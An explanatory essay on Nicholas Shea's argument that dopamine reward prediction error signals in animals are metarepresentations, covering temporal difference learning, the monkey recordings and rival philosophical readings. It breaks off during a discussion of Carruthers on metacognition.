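# Nicholas Shea's argument that reward prediction error signals are metarepresentational

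## How reward prediction errors work, and what a metarepresentation is

Many animals learn what to expect with the help of a brain signal that tracks the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that this signal is a metarepresentation, meaning that it represents something about another representation, the animal's own estimate of reward. Shea, then at Oxford, made this argument in "Reward Prediction Error Signals Are Meta-representational", published in the philosophy journal *Noûs* online in June 2012 and in print in 2014 (48(2), 314–341).

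### Learning from errors

Suppose a rat has a lever that sometimes delivers food. Somewhere in its brain the rat stores a value estimate, an expectation of how much reward a press will bring. In the simplest model of learning, each press changes the estimate in two steps:

error = reward − estimate

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error

The error in the first line is the reward prediction error. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.4, the learning rate is 0.1, and a food pellet counts as a reward of 1. The rat presses and gets a pellet. The error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46. The next press brings no pellet, so the error is 0 − 0.46 = −0.46 and the estimate falls to 0.414.

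The rat doesn't need to remember earlier presses to do this. The estimate is a running average that gives more weight to recent outcomes. If 70% of presses produce a reward, the estimate moves towards 0.7 and then fluctuates around it, because at 0.7 the many small positive errors (0.3 each) and the fewer large negative ones (−0.7 each) cancel out.

According to *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post with the same title as Shea's paper, the paper mainly uses a model of this kind, in which the reward follows immediately and the estimates are assigned to actions.

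There is behavioural evidence that animals learn from errors, and do not simply learn that things which occur together go together. It comes from an effect that psychologists call blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then pairs the light with a sound, and food follows the pair every time. The sound is now as reliable a sign of food as the light, yet the rat's behaviour shows that it has learned nothing about the sound. The error rule explains why, provided that the estimate adds up the predictions from all the cues present. The light already predicts the food in full, so the error is zero and there is nothing for the sound to pick up. (Some theorists explain blocking by changes in attention instead.)

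### Rewards that come later

The simple rule cannot handle delayed outcomes. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) give the example of a rat in a maze, where a wrong turn may lead to a dead end only many steps later. The rat then has to work out which of its turns to avoid. It could wait until the end of the run to correct all its estimates, but it would have to remember every step.

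Temporal difference learning gets round the wait. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced this family of algorithms into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, and engineers have used it widely since. The learner corrects each estimate by comparing it with the reward and the estimate that come next:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here δ (delta) is the error, and r is the reward that arrives on this step. A state is the situation the learner is in, such as a particular junction in the maze or the moment half a second after a light comes on. V(current state) is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come from the current state, and V(next state) is the same estimate for the next state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. As before, the learner multiplies the error by the learning rate and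 adds the result to the old estimate, V(current state).

If the learner's estimates were accurate, the value of a situation would equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Any gap between the two means that the estimates need correcting, and the learner can calculate it one step later, without waiting for the end of the sequence. Of the three terms on the right of the formula, only r comes from outside the learner, while the other two involve estimates it has stored.

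With training, the prediction error moves from a reward to the cue that predicts it. Suppose a light comes on without warning, and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a moment later. Suppose also that γ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and every estimate starts at zero. The estimate for the time before the light stays at zero, because nothing predicts the light. On the first trial the juice produces an error of 1, and the estimate for the light rises to 0.1. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.1, because the learner has gone from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.1, and the juice produces an error of 0.9. On the third trial the errors are 0.19 at the light and 0.81 at the juice. After twenty trials they are about 0.88 and 0.12, and with enough training nearly the whole error occurs at the light. If the juice then fails to come, the error at the time it was due is close to −1.

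### The recordings from monkeys

Sutton and Barto drew inspiration for their algorithm from behavioural data on how animals learn, but they did not design it to describe neurons. It entered neuroscience through recordings from dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that send the chemical dopamine to areas involved in motivation and action.

Researchers already had good reasons to link dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways associated with dopamine neurons through an implanted electrode, often choosing this over food and sex. Animals learn more slowly to press a lever for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. The obvious interpretation was that dopamine neurons just respond to rewards.

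Schultz and colleagues set out evidence against that reading, in an article that reviews recordings Schultz and co-workers had published over the previous decade. They had recorded from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and got a reward for doing so. The article compares three conditions:

- **Unpredicted reward.** Before the monkey had learned the task, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after a drop of juice arrived.
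- **Predicted reward.** After several days of training, the burst came when the light went on. The juice, when it arrived, no longer produced one.
- **Predicted reward withheld.** Sometimes a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice. The neurons still fired at the light, but their activity then dropped well below its normal background rate at the moment when the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, with no event in between to mark the time.

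The pattern is the one in the worked example. Setting it beside the prediction of the older view shows where the two come apart:

| Event | If the neurons simply signalled reward | If they signalled the error δ | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, unpredicted | Burst | Burst (positive error) | Burst |
| Light that predicts juice | No change | Burst (positive error) | Burst |
| Juice, predicted | Burst | No change (zero error) | No change |
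| Predicted juice withheld | No change | Dip (negative error) | Dip |

The older view could explain the second row, since stimuli that regularly precede rewards come to function as rewards themselves, and perhaps the light had done so. But this doesn't explain the third row, where the neurons had stopped responding to the same juice. Nor does it explain the dip, where firing changed when the juice was due even though no rewarding event occurred. Later work by Hollerman and Schultz, which the 1997 article mentions in a note, raises the same problem. When they delivered a fully predicted drop of juice half a second earlier or later than usual, the burst to the juice returned.

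The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* now treats the idea that these neurons encode raw reward as a popular misconception.

Shea holds that the signal's content includes an amount, so it matters how closely dopamine firing follows the size of the error as well as its sign. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that 75–80% of dopamine neurons respond to unpredicted food or liquid, with bursts that begin within a tenth of a second and can triple the firing rate. Firing can fall much less than it can rise, because the background rate is only three to five impulses a second and cannot drop below zero. However, researchers who measured how long the pause in firing lasted found that the response to negative errors is graded too.

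The blog post *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* describes the monkeys as having nothing to do, which would make their expectations purely about what follows a light. In the lever task, however, they had to act, and the juice failed to come because they had acted incorrectly. This difference affects how well the recordings fit Shea's simplified model. Even so, the burst at the light is produced by the temporal difference version of the model, not by the two-line rule with its single estimate for an action.

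Shea took the science as settled enough to build on, calling it "as strong a scientific consensus as a philosopher could possibly hope for" (quoted in the blog post). That was a fair description in 2012, although later findings have complicated the picture. But the consensus was about what makes the neurons fire. Neuroscientists often add that the firing "represents" or "encodes" a prediction error, usually without any particular theory of representation in mind. It takes further argument to establish whether the firing represents anything and, if so, what.

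### Representation and metarepresentation

Here, a representation is an internal state with content. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) starts from words and symbols, which are physical things with meaning, and takes mental representations to be physical things with meaning too. In one of Shea's examples, a cook working out how much pasta to boil has a thought with the content that each person needs 150 grams. Representations need not be conscious. For example, someone walking down a busy street adjusts their gait from moment to moment by processing information about the path and the other people on it, mostly without noticing.

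Philosophers have not agreed on what gives a mental representation its content, but they can still say a good deal about what having content involves. If a state has the kind of content that a belief has, it has a correctness condition, which is what must be the case for the representation to be correct. The cook's thought is correct if each person needs 150 grams, and incorrect if they need 100. A representation that works more like an instruction is satisfied if the system that receives it does what the instruction requires. Philosophers use the term "satisfaction condition" to cover both cases.

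The rat's value estimate is a first-order representation, meaning one about the world. An estimate of 0.46 is correct if pressing the lever brings an average reward of 0.46, and incorrect if the true average is 0.7. Whether it is correct depends on the lever and the food, and the condition for correctness doesn't involve what any representation means.

A metarepresentation is a representation whose content concerns the content of another representation. Being about another representation is not enough, as an example from the blog post shows. Someone in a shop points at a price tag and remarks that it came out of a dot-matrix printer. The tag is a representation, but the remark is not a metarepresentation, because it concerns only the tag's form. If the person remarks instead that the price is lower than last week's, the remark depends on what the tag means. That remark would still be true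 if the tag were replaced with a handwritten one showing the same price, but the remark about the printer would become false.

A person can also read the tag and then talk only about the goods. Someone may say "This lamp costs forty pounds" only because they read the tag, but the statement is about the lamp, and it would be correct or incorrect even if the shop had no tags. A state can therefore depend causally on a representation without being about that representation's content.

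Shea requires that a metarepresentational signal's correctness or satisfaction condition include a representational property of another state. It isn't enough for the signal to depend on that state, because the activity of many brain cells depends on the activity of other cells. Metarepresentation would then be everywhere, and Shea's claim would be trivial.

These metarepresentations are also non-conceptual. Shea uses this term for representations without meaningful parts, which a creature can use without having concepts. The sentence "roses are red" has parts that keep their meaning in other sentences, and someone who thinks that roses are red has a concept of roses and a concept of redness. A burst of firing has a size, but it doesn't have one part that stands for the lever and another that stands for the food. The burst as a whole can still have a correctness condition.

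Shea's claim is surprising because the familiar examples of metarepresentation are thoughts about thoughts. Someone who thinks that Anna wrongly believes the shop is open represents both Anna's belief and its content, and apparently needs the concept of belief to do so. Few animals seem likely to have that concept. Shea notes that psychologists dispute whether even human infants represent what other people believe or merely track how those people behave. Judging by these examples, metarepresentation is a sophisticated ability that develops late and that most animals never acquire.

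Shea's paper attributes reward prediction errors to humans, other primates and rodents, and "perhaps even insects". The caution about insects is justified. For bees, Schultz and colleagues cite a model in which the error signal guides the choice between flowers that yield variable amounts. The model matches how bees forage, but a match with behaviour is weaker evidence than a recording from a neuron. The evidence for rats and monkeys is much better. If Shea is right, a rat forms a metarepresentation whenever it gets a pellet it did not expect, without having any concept of belief, expectation or representation.

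## Shea's case that the signal is about the agent's own estimates

Shea's argument combines a test for metarepresentation with a claim about what the error signal represents. The test, as quoted in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, is that a "representational property must figure in M's correctness condition or satisfaction condition", where M is the signal. A representational property is one that a state has because of its content, such as representing an average reward of 0.4, or being incorrect. The firing rate of the neurons involved and their position in the brain are not representational properties.

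Suppose two rats both expect an average reward of 0.4 from a lever. Stronger connections between brain cells represent higher estimates in one rat and lower estimates in the other. Each rat gets a pellet worth 1, and its brain produces an error signal of 0.6. If the signal is correct whenever the estimate is 0.6 below the reward, it is correct in both rats. It then passes the test, because its correctness depends on the amount the estimate represents. If it were correct only when certain connections had a certain strength, it would fail, like the remark about the dot-matrix printer.

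Shea offers the test as a sufficient condition for metarepresentation, so a signal that fails it might still be a metarepresentation for some other reason.

### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A signal is a metarepresentation if it has a correctness condition or a satisfaction condition that concerns the content of another representation.
2. An agent that learns from reward has first-order representations of the average reward that each action will bring.
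3. The reward prediction error signal has an indicative content: that the content of one of these representations differs from the current feedback, and by how much.
4. The signal also has an imperative content: that the representation be revised upwards or downwards in proportion.
5. The correctness condition of the indicative content, and the satisfaction condition of the imperative content, both concern the content of the agent's first-order representation.
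6. Therefore, reward prediction error signals are metarepresentations.

Shea's argument is valid, and either of the signal's two contents would be enough for its conclusion, because the test requires only a correctness condition or a satisfaction condition. So a critic who accepts the test and accepts that the agent has value estimates must reject both the indicative and the imperative content, at least as Shea describes them.

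### What each part of the model represents

Shea's simplified model consists of an estimate for each action, the reward feedback, and the error signal. Suppose a rat can press either of two levers. Its estimate is 0.4 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, and it usually presses the lever with the higher estimate.

Each estimate represents the average reward for pressing one lever. It rises and falls with the rewards that lever has produced, and the rat uses it to choose between levers. Choosing by the estimates gets the rat more food only if the lever with the higher estimate actually yields more. Suppose the left lever yields an average reward of 0.7 and the right one 0.6. If the rat presses the right lever because its estimate for the left is too low, it gets less food. Shea relies on explanations of this form, in which representing the world correctly explains success and misrepresenting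 it explains failure.

The feedback registers the reward for the rat's latest press, which is 1 for a pellet and 0 for nothing. Theorists disagree about what counts as a reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx contrasts the view that reward signals come from innate reinforcers, such as food and sex, with the view that they can also mark the achievement of acquired goals, such as fairness. Shea's argument requires only that the estimate has content and that the error signal's correctness depends on that content. It doesn't depend on which view of reward is right, or require the feedback to be a representation, although the blog post treats the feedback as one.

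Suppose the rat presses the left lever and gets a pellet. The error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The signal's indicative content, which is correct, is that the estimate for the left lever is 0.6 below the feedback. Its imperative content is that the estimate be revised upwards in proportion to the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the instruction is carried out if the estimate rises by 0.06 to 0.46. The estimate for the right lever does not change.

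Shea calls signals with both kinds of content "pushmi-pullyus", a term the philosopher Ruth Millikan took from the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Each content can go wrong without the other. If an electrode triggers a burst in the dopamine neurons when the reward was no better than expected, the indicative content is false, but the rest of the brain may still carry out the instruction. The estimate then rises, and the animal comes to overvalue whatever it has just done. This could partly explain why rats press a bar so persistently to stimulate these pathways. Conversely, when a drug blocks the dopamine receptors, a burst may correctly reflect the gap between the estimate and the reward while the estimate hardly changes.

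It is easy to misstate the indicative content. The blog post also glosses the signal as being about whether the expectation was correct, too low or too high. A later paper, *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, similarly describes it as indicating the inaccuracy of a point estimate, meaning an estimate that consists of a single number. But an estimate can differ from the latest reward without being inaccurate. Take a lever that delivers a pellet on 70% of presses, and a rat whose estimate is exactly 0.7:

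| Outcome of the press | Error | "The estimate differs from the feedback by this much" | "The estimate is inaccurate by this much" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet | +0.3 | Correct | Incorrect |
| No pellet | −0.7 | Correct | Incorrect |

If the signal represented the agent's estimate as inaccurate, a perfectly trained rat would produce a false signal after every press. Shea avoids this result by saying that the signal represents the estimate as different from the current feedback.

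Similarly, a single instruction in the signal's imperative content can make an accurate estimate slightly worse, even though following the instructions helps over many presses. After a pellet, for example, carrying out the instruction moves the estimate from its accurate value of 0.7 to 0.73.

### Why the signal should have these contents

So far Shea has only assigned contents to the signal. To show that it really has them, he needs a theory of what gives a brain state its content.

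Shea's work belongs to teleosemantics, a tradition that explains a state's content partly by what the state is for. Millikan and David Papineau, two of its leading figures, focused on how other parts of the system use a state. Very roughly, the content is the condition that must hold for those uses to succeed in the normal way. Shea argued that this isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why a creature with the representation succeeds. He argued that a simple representation must also carry information about the condition, which means that its occurrence must correlate with the condition.

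But correlation isn't enough either. In *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, Shea (2014) argues that patterns of firing that correlate with probability distributions also represent them because later processing uses the information in a way that leads to successful behaviour. A signal's content therefore depends on both its causes and its effects.

The error signal meets the requirement about causes if its size varies with the gap between the estimate and the reward. The recordings from monkeys suggest that it does, because the same drop of juice produced a burst before training and none afterwards. However, the signal also correlates with other things, including the gap between the latest reward and the lever's *true* average, which is a fact about the lever, not about what the animal represents. Once the animal's estimate is accurate, the two gaps are the same size.

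The requirement about use helps to separate them. Suppose a lever gives an average reward of 0.7 and a new rat's estimate is 0. The average error on the first press is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, so the estimate rises by 0.07 on average, and it tends to keep rising to about 0.7. If the signal instead tracked the gap between the reward and the true average, its positive and negative values would cancel out from the first press, as they do for a fully trained rat, and the estimate would not tend to rise, however wrong it was. The rat learns the lever's average reward because the signal depends on the rat's own estimate. If content has to help explain successful behaviour, this is a good reason to include the estimate in the signal's content.

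### When a cue arrives before the reward

Shea's simplified model does not cover the burst that monkeys' dopamine neurons produce in response to the light, before any juice arrives, so the argument needs an extra step.

Suppose the learner's estimate of future reward is 0 just before the light and 0.8 once the light is on. No reward has arrived yet, so r = 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The temporal difference error is:

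δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72

Shea's wording does not fit this case if "feedback" means reward. The reward at this moment and the earlier estimate are both 0, so they don't differ, yet the signal is 0.72. On that reading, the indicative content would be false every time a cue raised the expected reward.

The natural repair is to change what the signal compares the estimate with. The indicative content is then that the estimate for the earlier moment differs by 0.72 from the reward plus the discounted estimate for the present moment, and the imperative content is to revise the earlier estimate upwards. De Font Reaulx's slides describe the error as the difference between expectation and "discovery", a term broad enough to cover both a pellet and a light that predicts one.

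The argument still works with this change. The correctness condition in the simple model involves one represented amount and a reward. In the cue case it involves two represented amounts and no reward, which makes the condition even harder to state without mentioning what the learner represents.

Suppose the experimenter has disconnected the juice. The light no longer predicts juice, but the monkey has not had a chance to find out, so its estimate for the light is still 0.8 and the light still produces an error of 0.72. The monkey is wrong about the juice, but on the repaired reading its error signal is correct, because the two estimates do differ by 0.72 after discounting.

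This example also shows a drawback of the repair. The signal can be a correct metarepresentation and still make the learner's estimates less accurate. A reward corrects an estimate by comparing it with something that has actually happened. In the cue case, the learner uses one estimate to correct another, and if the first is wrong, the revision can make the second worse. Here the monkey's estimate for the moment before the light was 0, which was right now that no juice is coming, but the signal starts to raise it.

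Even when the juice is working, carrying out the instruction once may achieve little. If the light comes without warning, most moments like the one before it are not followed by a light, and small negative errors at those moments push the estimate back down. But if a tone always comes just before the light, the estimate for the tone rises towards 0.72, and the error at the light shrinks towards zero.

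*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* places Shea's account in an actor-critic framework, in which the critic holds value estimates, the actor holds tendencies to perform particular actions, and the same error adjusts both. The error instructs the actor to make the latest action more or less likely. That instruction may not pass Shea's test, because a tendency to press a lever isn't obviously a representation of anything. The instruction to the critic does pass, because the critic's estimates have content.

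It therefore matters that the signal reaches the critic. If dopamine adjusted only the actor, the signal would not carry an instruction to revise an estimate. Its indicative content would also be harder to defend, because no later process would use the signal to correct an estimate.

### What Shea does not claim

The metarepresentation is non-conceptual, so Shea does not claim that the rat has a concept of reward or expectation. That would be a much stronger claim, because Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) hold that a creature can use concepts only if it is capable of some language-like processing.

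A burst of firing may be about one particular estimate even if no part of it stands for that estimate. Its target may depend on which action the animal has just performed and which estimate it used, much as the position of a teacher's tick on the page settles which sum it is about, though no part of the tick names the sum. The blog post describes the errors as "indexed" to specific expectations.

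The blog post also points out that the brain may not store a separate number for every option. It may instead work out expected rewards when it needs them, partly by simulating what would happen, which would make it harder to say exactly what an error should change. This gives some reason to doubt the premise that there is an estimate for each action. The post concludes that we know less about the structure of reward expectations than about whether the error signals are metarepresentational. But a signal's exact correctness condition is unclear if we don't know which representation the signal is about.

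Shea makes no claim about consciousness in this argument. In the 2018 book, he sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires, and uses "subpersonal" for representations that lack these complications. On this view, the error signal is a process in the rat's brain that represents something about an estimate in the same brain. The rat need not notice that it was wrong, or understand anything about minds, including its own.

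### The argument on Shea's later theory

*Representation in Cognitive Science* sets out a more general theory of content, which starts from a system's task functions. These are, roughly, outcomes that the system produces reliably in varying conditions and that have become established because natural selection favoured them, they helped the organism to survive, or the organism learned to produce them from feedback. Content then depends on how the system achieves these outcomes. An internal state can have content because it correlates with some condition, or because relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. Shea also requires an "unmediated" explanation, in which the correlation or match explains the system's success directly and not by way of some other correlation.

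The rat fits this scheme fairly well. Getting food from the better lever is a plausible task function, and feedback has established it. The value estimates help explain how the rat does this, because they correlate with how much food the levers deliver. The error signal also helps explain this, because it correlates with the gap between an estimate and the reward, and reducing that gap over many presses makes the estimates more accurate.

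The signal also correlates with facts about the levers, such as an increase in a lever's average reward, but that correlation seems to explain less. If a lever's average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9, a rat that still expects 0.4 will get mostly positive errors. So will a rat that expects 0.4 from a lever that is new to it but has always averaged 0.9. Both rats learn because their estimates are too low, even though only one of the levers has changed.

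Chapter 7 of the book distinguishes descriptive from directive representation, which corresponds to the earlier distinction between indicative and imperative content. Roughly, a descriptive state helps the system by matching a condition that already holds, and a directive state helps by bringing a condition about. The error signal seems to do both, since it matches an existing gap and causes a revision. So the argument can still rely on either kind of content.

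The directive half of Shea's claim needs defence because many things cause changes without being instructions, as when rain makes a river rise. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, observes that philosophers have concentrated on descriptive content, although neuroscientists also ascribe content to motor commands and error signals. Ward asks what makes a directive state a representation. On Shea's account, dopamine must alter the estimate in a way that helps to explain how the animal gets more reward. It does, because the changes gradually bring the estimates closer to the rewards the levers deliver.

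The hardest question for the argument on this theory is whether the signal correlates with the estimate's content or only with the physical state that stores it. Within a single rat, the two correlate perfectly. A sceptic could therefore explain the learning without metarepresentation by saying that the burst changes the connections between cells, the connections correlate with how much reward the lever gives, and the rat chooses accordingly. On this account, the estimate represents the lever, but the burst represents nothing about the estimate. The theory seems to allow this reply, because the book introduces content as a link between neural activity and "distal features of the agent's environment", and the estimate is inside the agent.

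Shea can answer by pointing to the two rats with opposite coding. The same error strengthens connections in one and weakens them in the other, so no rule about connection strength covers both. But in both rats the estimate was 0.4 and the reward was 1, which also explains why 0.6 is the right size for the error. An explanation that applies to both rats therefore has to mention the amount that the estimate represents.

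A critic could reply that each rat's learning still has a complete physical explanation, to which content adds nothing. Frances Egan raised a similar worry about the 2018 theory as a whole in a review to which Shea replied, arguing that contents explain nothing on that theory. But this objection would apply equally to the contents of the value estimates and those of the error signal. Someone who accepts that the rat represents how much reward a lever gives, because this helps explain how it gets food, can't use Egan's objection to reject only the metarepresentation.

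## Rival readings of the signal and where they part from Shea's

In the blog post *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, an early reader called Shea's conclusion "very difficult to resist" once the definition of metarepresentation is compared with a description of the error signal. Shea still expected resistance, and the fourth section of his paper, "How to Deflate a Metarepresentational Reading", partly discusses the philosophers Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers. A deflationary reading accepts the science but explains the error signal without giving it content about another representation.

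### Could the signal be about the lever?

The most natural deflationary reading is that the signal is only about rewards. A person can read a lamp's price tag and then talk only about the lamp. Perhaps the rat's brain likewise uses its estimate of reward to produce a signal that is only about the lever.

The simple learning rule supports this idea. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is the sum of 0.1 times the latest reward, 0.09 times the one before, 0.081 times the one before that, and so on, plus a contribution from the starting value, whose weight falls to about half of one per cent after 50 presses. The estimate is then effectively a weighted average of past rewards, and the error is the difference between the new reward and that average. The reward and the average are both facts about the world, so a signal about the difference between them would be first-order.

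One way to choose between this reading and Shea's is to use Shea's own method. The philosopher Rosa Cao, commenting on an earlier version of Sebastián and Artiga's paper *Information and Metacognition*, describes that method as a matter of counterfactuals. When a signal correlates with two things, we ask which correlation contributes to the system's performing its task. The cases below illustrate this method but are not Shea's own examples.

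On the first version, the signal concerns the lever's true average. Suppose a lever delivers varying amounts of juice, worth 0.5 on average, and a run of large drops has raised the rat's estimate to 0.8. The next press brings a drop worth 0.6. The error is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the estimate falls to 0.78. If the signal meant "this reward was 0.2 below the lever's average", it would be false, because the reward was 0.1 above the average. Yet the downward correction is right, since it brings the estimate closer to 0.5. A signal that gave the true difference between the reward and the average would have been +0.1, and the same learning rule would have raised the estimate to 0.81. So on this reading the rat learns because its signal is false, and would have done worse with a true one, which is hard to accept if correct representation is supposed to explain success.

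This example doesn't count against the version about past rewards, because the weighted average of the earlier drops was 0.8 and the new drop was 0.2 below it. To test this version, we need a case in which the estimate differs from the weighted average of past rewards.

Electrical stimulation of the dopamine neurons could make a rat's estimate differ from the weighted average of its earlier rewards. Suppose that average is 0.5, but stimulation has pushed the estimate up to 0.8. A drop worth 0.6 then produces an error of −0.2. The drop was better than the earlier average, so "0.2 below the earlier rewards" is false, but lowering the estimate is still the right correction. Without any stimulation, a rat may also start with an estimate of 0.8 for a new lever because it looks like another lever that gave large rewards. The rat has no earlier rewards from the new lever, but the error usefully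 lowers its estimate on the first press.

In each row below, the lever's true average is 0.5, the reward is 0.6 and the error is −0.2, so lowering the estimate improves it.

| Why the estimate is 0.8 | "The reward was 0.2 below the true average" | "The reward was 0.2 below the average of earlier rewards" | "The estimate is 0.2 above the feedback" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of large drops | False | True | True |
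| Electrical stimulation | False | False | True |
| Resemblance to another lever | False | No earlier rewards | True |

A deflationist could widen the history to include the other lever, and perhaps even the stimulation. This will always work, because every estimate has causes, but then the events on the list have in common only that they shaped the estimate. The weights raise the same difficulty. If a second rat gets the same rewards but has a learning rate of 0.5, the latest drop makes up half of its estimate instead of a tenth. The two rats' signals would be about two different averages of the same rewards, and the only reason to pick out either average is that it matches what one of the rats expects.

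On one first-order reading that fits all three rows of the table, the signal means only that the reward was 0.2 less than 0.8. The estimate determines which amount the reward is compared with, but the signal isn't about the estimate, much as someone in Paris who says "It's raining" says something about Paris without mentioning where they are. The signal is correct on this reading whenever it is correct on Shea's, so adding rows to the table couldn't distinguish the two.

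I think this reading is better than the other two, and the case against it is less direct. Registering that 0.6 is less than 0.8 helps a rat only if it expected 0.8, so an explanation of why the signal helps has to reintroduce the estimate.

The imperative content is even harder to treat this way, because the signal causes the rest of the brain to lower the estimate, not the reward or the lever. A deflationist who adopts this reading therefore also has to deny that the signal has imperative content, since on Shea's test either the indicative or the imperative content is enough to make the signal metarepresentational.

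### Why correlation cannot decide

Measuring what the signal correlates with best would not settle what it represents, as Sebastián and Artiga show in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*. They target theories that explain content by correlation alone. On the version they examine most closely, a state represents whatever is most likely to produce it, unless another state in the system is a better sign of that thing.

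Suppose someone watches a red object move. One state in the visual system registers the colour and another the motion. Together they cause a third state, which represents a moving red object. Errors can arise between the object and the first two states, so the third state usually correlates at least as well with those two states as with the object. The theory then implies that the third state represents other brain states, which would make ordinary vision metarepresentational.

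Cao objected that vision often reaches the same final state by different routes. A surface looks red in sunshine and in shade, although the early visual states differ, so the final state may correlate better with the surface than with any one early state. Sebastián and Artiga replied that the final state still correlates better with the occurrence of one or another of those early states than with the surface.

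They argue that the theory can also lead to the opposite mistake. Thinking that one is seeing red may require a stronger visual signal than seeing red does. The thought can then be a better sign of a red object than the visual state is, and in some environments the theory would imply that the thought is about the object.

The error signal has the same structure as their first example. Past rewards shape the estimate, and the estimate helps cause the error. The error probably correlates better with the gap between the estimate and the reward than with any comparison among rewards. But Shea can't base his argument on that correlation, because the same reasoning would imply that the visual state is a metarepresentation.

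Sebastián and Artiga cite Shea's 2014 paper only in a footnote, for the view that a metarepresentation must represent its target *as* a representation, and do not examine his argument about reward. They do consider the kind of remedy Shea favours, adding function to correlation. A metarepresentation would then be a state whose function is to indicate another representation. They worry that the problem may return, because we would still need to explain why a state has the function of indicating one thing and not the other. They add that if an account of function is specific enough to explain this, correlation may be unnecessary.

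In reward learning, how the brain uses the signal provides an answer. The visual state guides what a person does about the object, whereas the error signal changes an estimate. Cao makes the general point that when a system has to deal with its own states, perhaps to revise them, the relevant functions will concern those states. Cao also sees no harm in correlation turning out to be superfluous. That would matter more for Shea, whose theory requires correlation as well as use, but the error signal meets both requirements.

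### Does the signal evaluate instead of representing?

Carrie Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, accepts that error signals have content but denies that they represent anything. She discusses predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and passes on only what it failed to predict. If everything were always on fire, for example, a brain that expected fire would waste energy by signalling smoke. Figdor holds that an error signal *evaluates* the prediction, and she puts its content roughly as "Discrepancy of this size in this direction."

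Figdor gives three reasons for separating evaluations from representations. The first is that a belief is supposed to match the world and a desire is supposed to make the world match it, whereas an error signal is only supposed to encode a failure to match. She resists the reply that the signal matches a discrepancy, because she doesn't want to add discrepancies to the list of things that exist. This seems overcautious. A statement that one lamp costs ten pounds more than another can be right or wrong without anyone having to believe in a third object besides the lamps.

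Her second reason is that a false theory can yield true predictions. The signal's function is to move the brain towards better predictions, which differs from judging whether the brain's model of the world is true. Shea can agree, because on his account the signal doesn't represent the estimate as inaccurate.

The third reason draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske's "Xerox principle", which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Figdor infers that if error signals were representations, their content would have to match the world, and part of the model's content would have to match theirs. But the principle is about carrying information, and not every representation works by having its content copied. A teacher who writes "two too high" beside a sum represents something about the pupil's answer. The pupil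 changes the answer in response, without copying the comment into it.

Figdor thinks error signals can go wrong, and she calls this misevaluation. If a prediction is off by 0.2, a signal that encodes 0.3 is pessimistic and one that encodes 0.1 is optimistic. A person reaching for a cup might overcorrect in the first case and undercorrect in the second. Figdor thinks this distinguishes evaluations from propositions, because a misevaluation has a size and a direction, whereas a proposition is just true or false.

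However, many representations are also inaccurate by degrees. A value estimate of 0.46 for a lever that averages 0.7 is too low by 0.24, and Figdor grants in a footnote that philosophers assess maplike representations for accuracy, which comes in degrees. A signal that misevaluates when it fails to encode the actual difference has a correctness condition, which in the case of reward refers to the amount the animal expected. Shea's test seems to require nothing more, so Figdor and Shea seem to disagree here mainly about the word "representation".

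Figdor also argues directly against Shea, saying that his account of the signals' indicative and imperative contents is "not the most perspicuous interpretation" of error signals. She objects to the imperative content because the brain may discount a small or unreliable error, or respond by acting instead of revising a prediction. The instruction would then be optional, which makes little sense. This objection has some force for perception, where the brain may do several things with an error, but less for the reward model, where every error changes the estimate in proportion to its size. A lower learning rate makes that change smaller but doesn't make it optional.

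Figdor objects that the indicative content treats every wrong prediction as equally false, whether it missed narrowly or wildly. This would be a good objection if the signal meant only "the estimate is false", but the passage she quotes from Shea includes "by how much".

Figdor's more interesting objection is that a brain sends no error signal when its prediction is right, so the supposed metarepresentation would never represent a prediction as correct. She asks why a system that represents its own predictions would stop doing so whenever they succeed. One possible answer is that dopamine neurons keep firing at their background rate when a predicted reward arrives. That rate could represent an error of zero, depending on how later cells use it. Even if it doesn't, a signal can have a correctness condition without reporting every situation. A smoke alarm that gives no signal when the air is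 clean can still give a false alarm, and Figdor allows that an error signal may encode a difference when there is none.

### Monitoring without metarepresentation

Proust and Carruthers approach the subject from research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Much of this research concerns feelings, such as being sure of an answer or having a name on the tip of one's tongue. The psychologist Robert Hampton found what may be a related ability in monkeys. He sometimes let them decline a memory test, and they did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take.

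Carruthers argues that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the ability they use to interpret others. Few animals have much of that ability, so he looks for first-order explanations of results like Hampton's. On such an explanation, a monkey with a faint memory expects a reward only weakly and so prefers the safer option, without having to represent its memory as faint.

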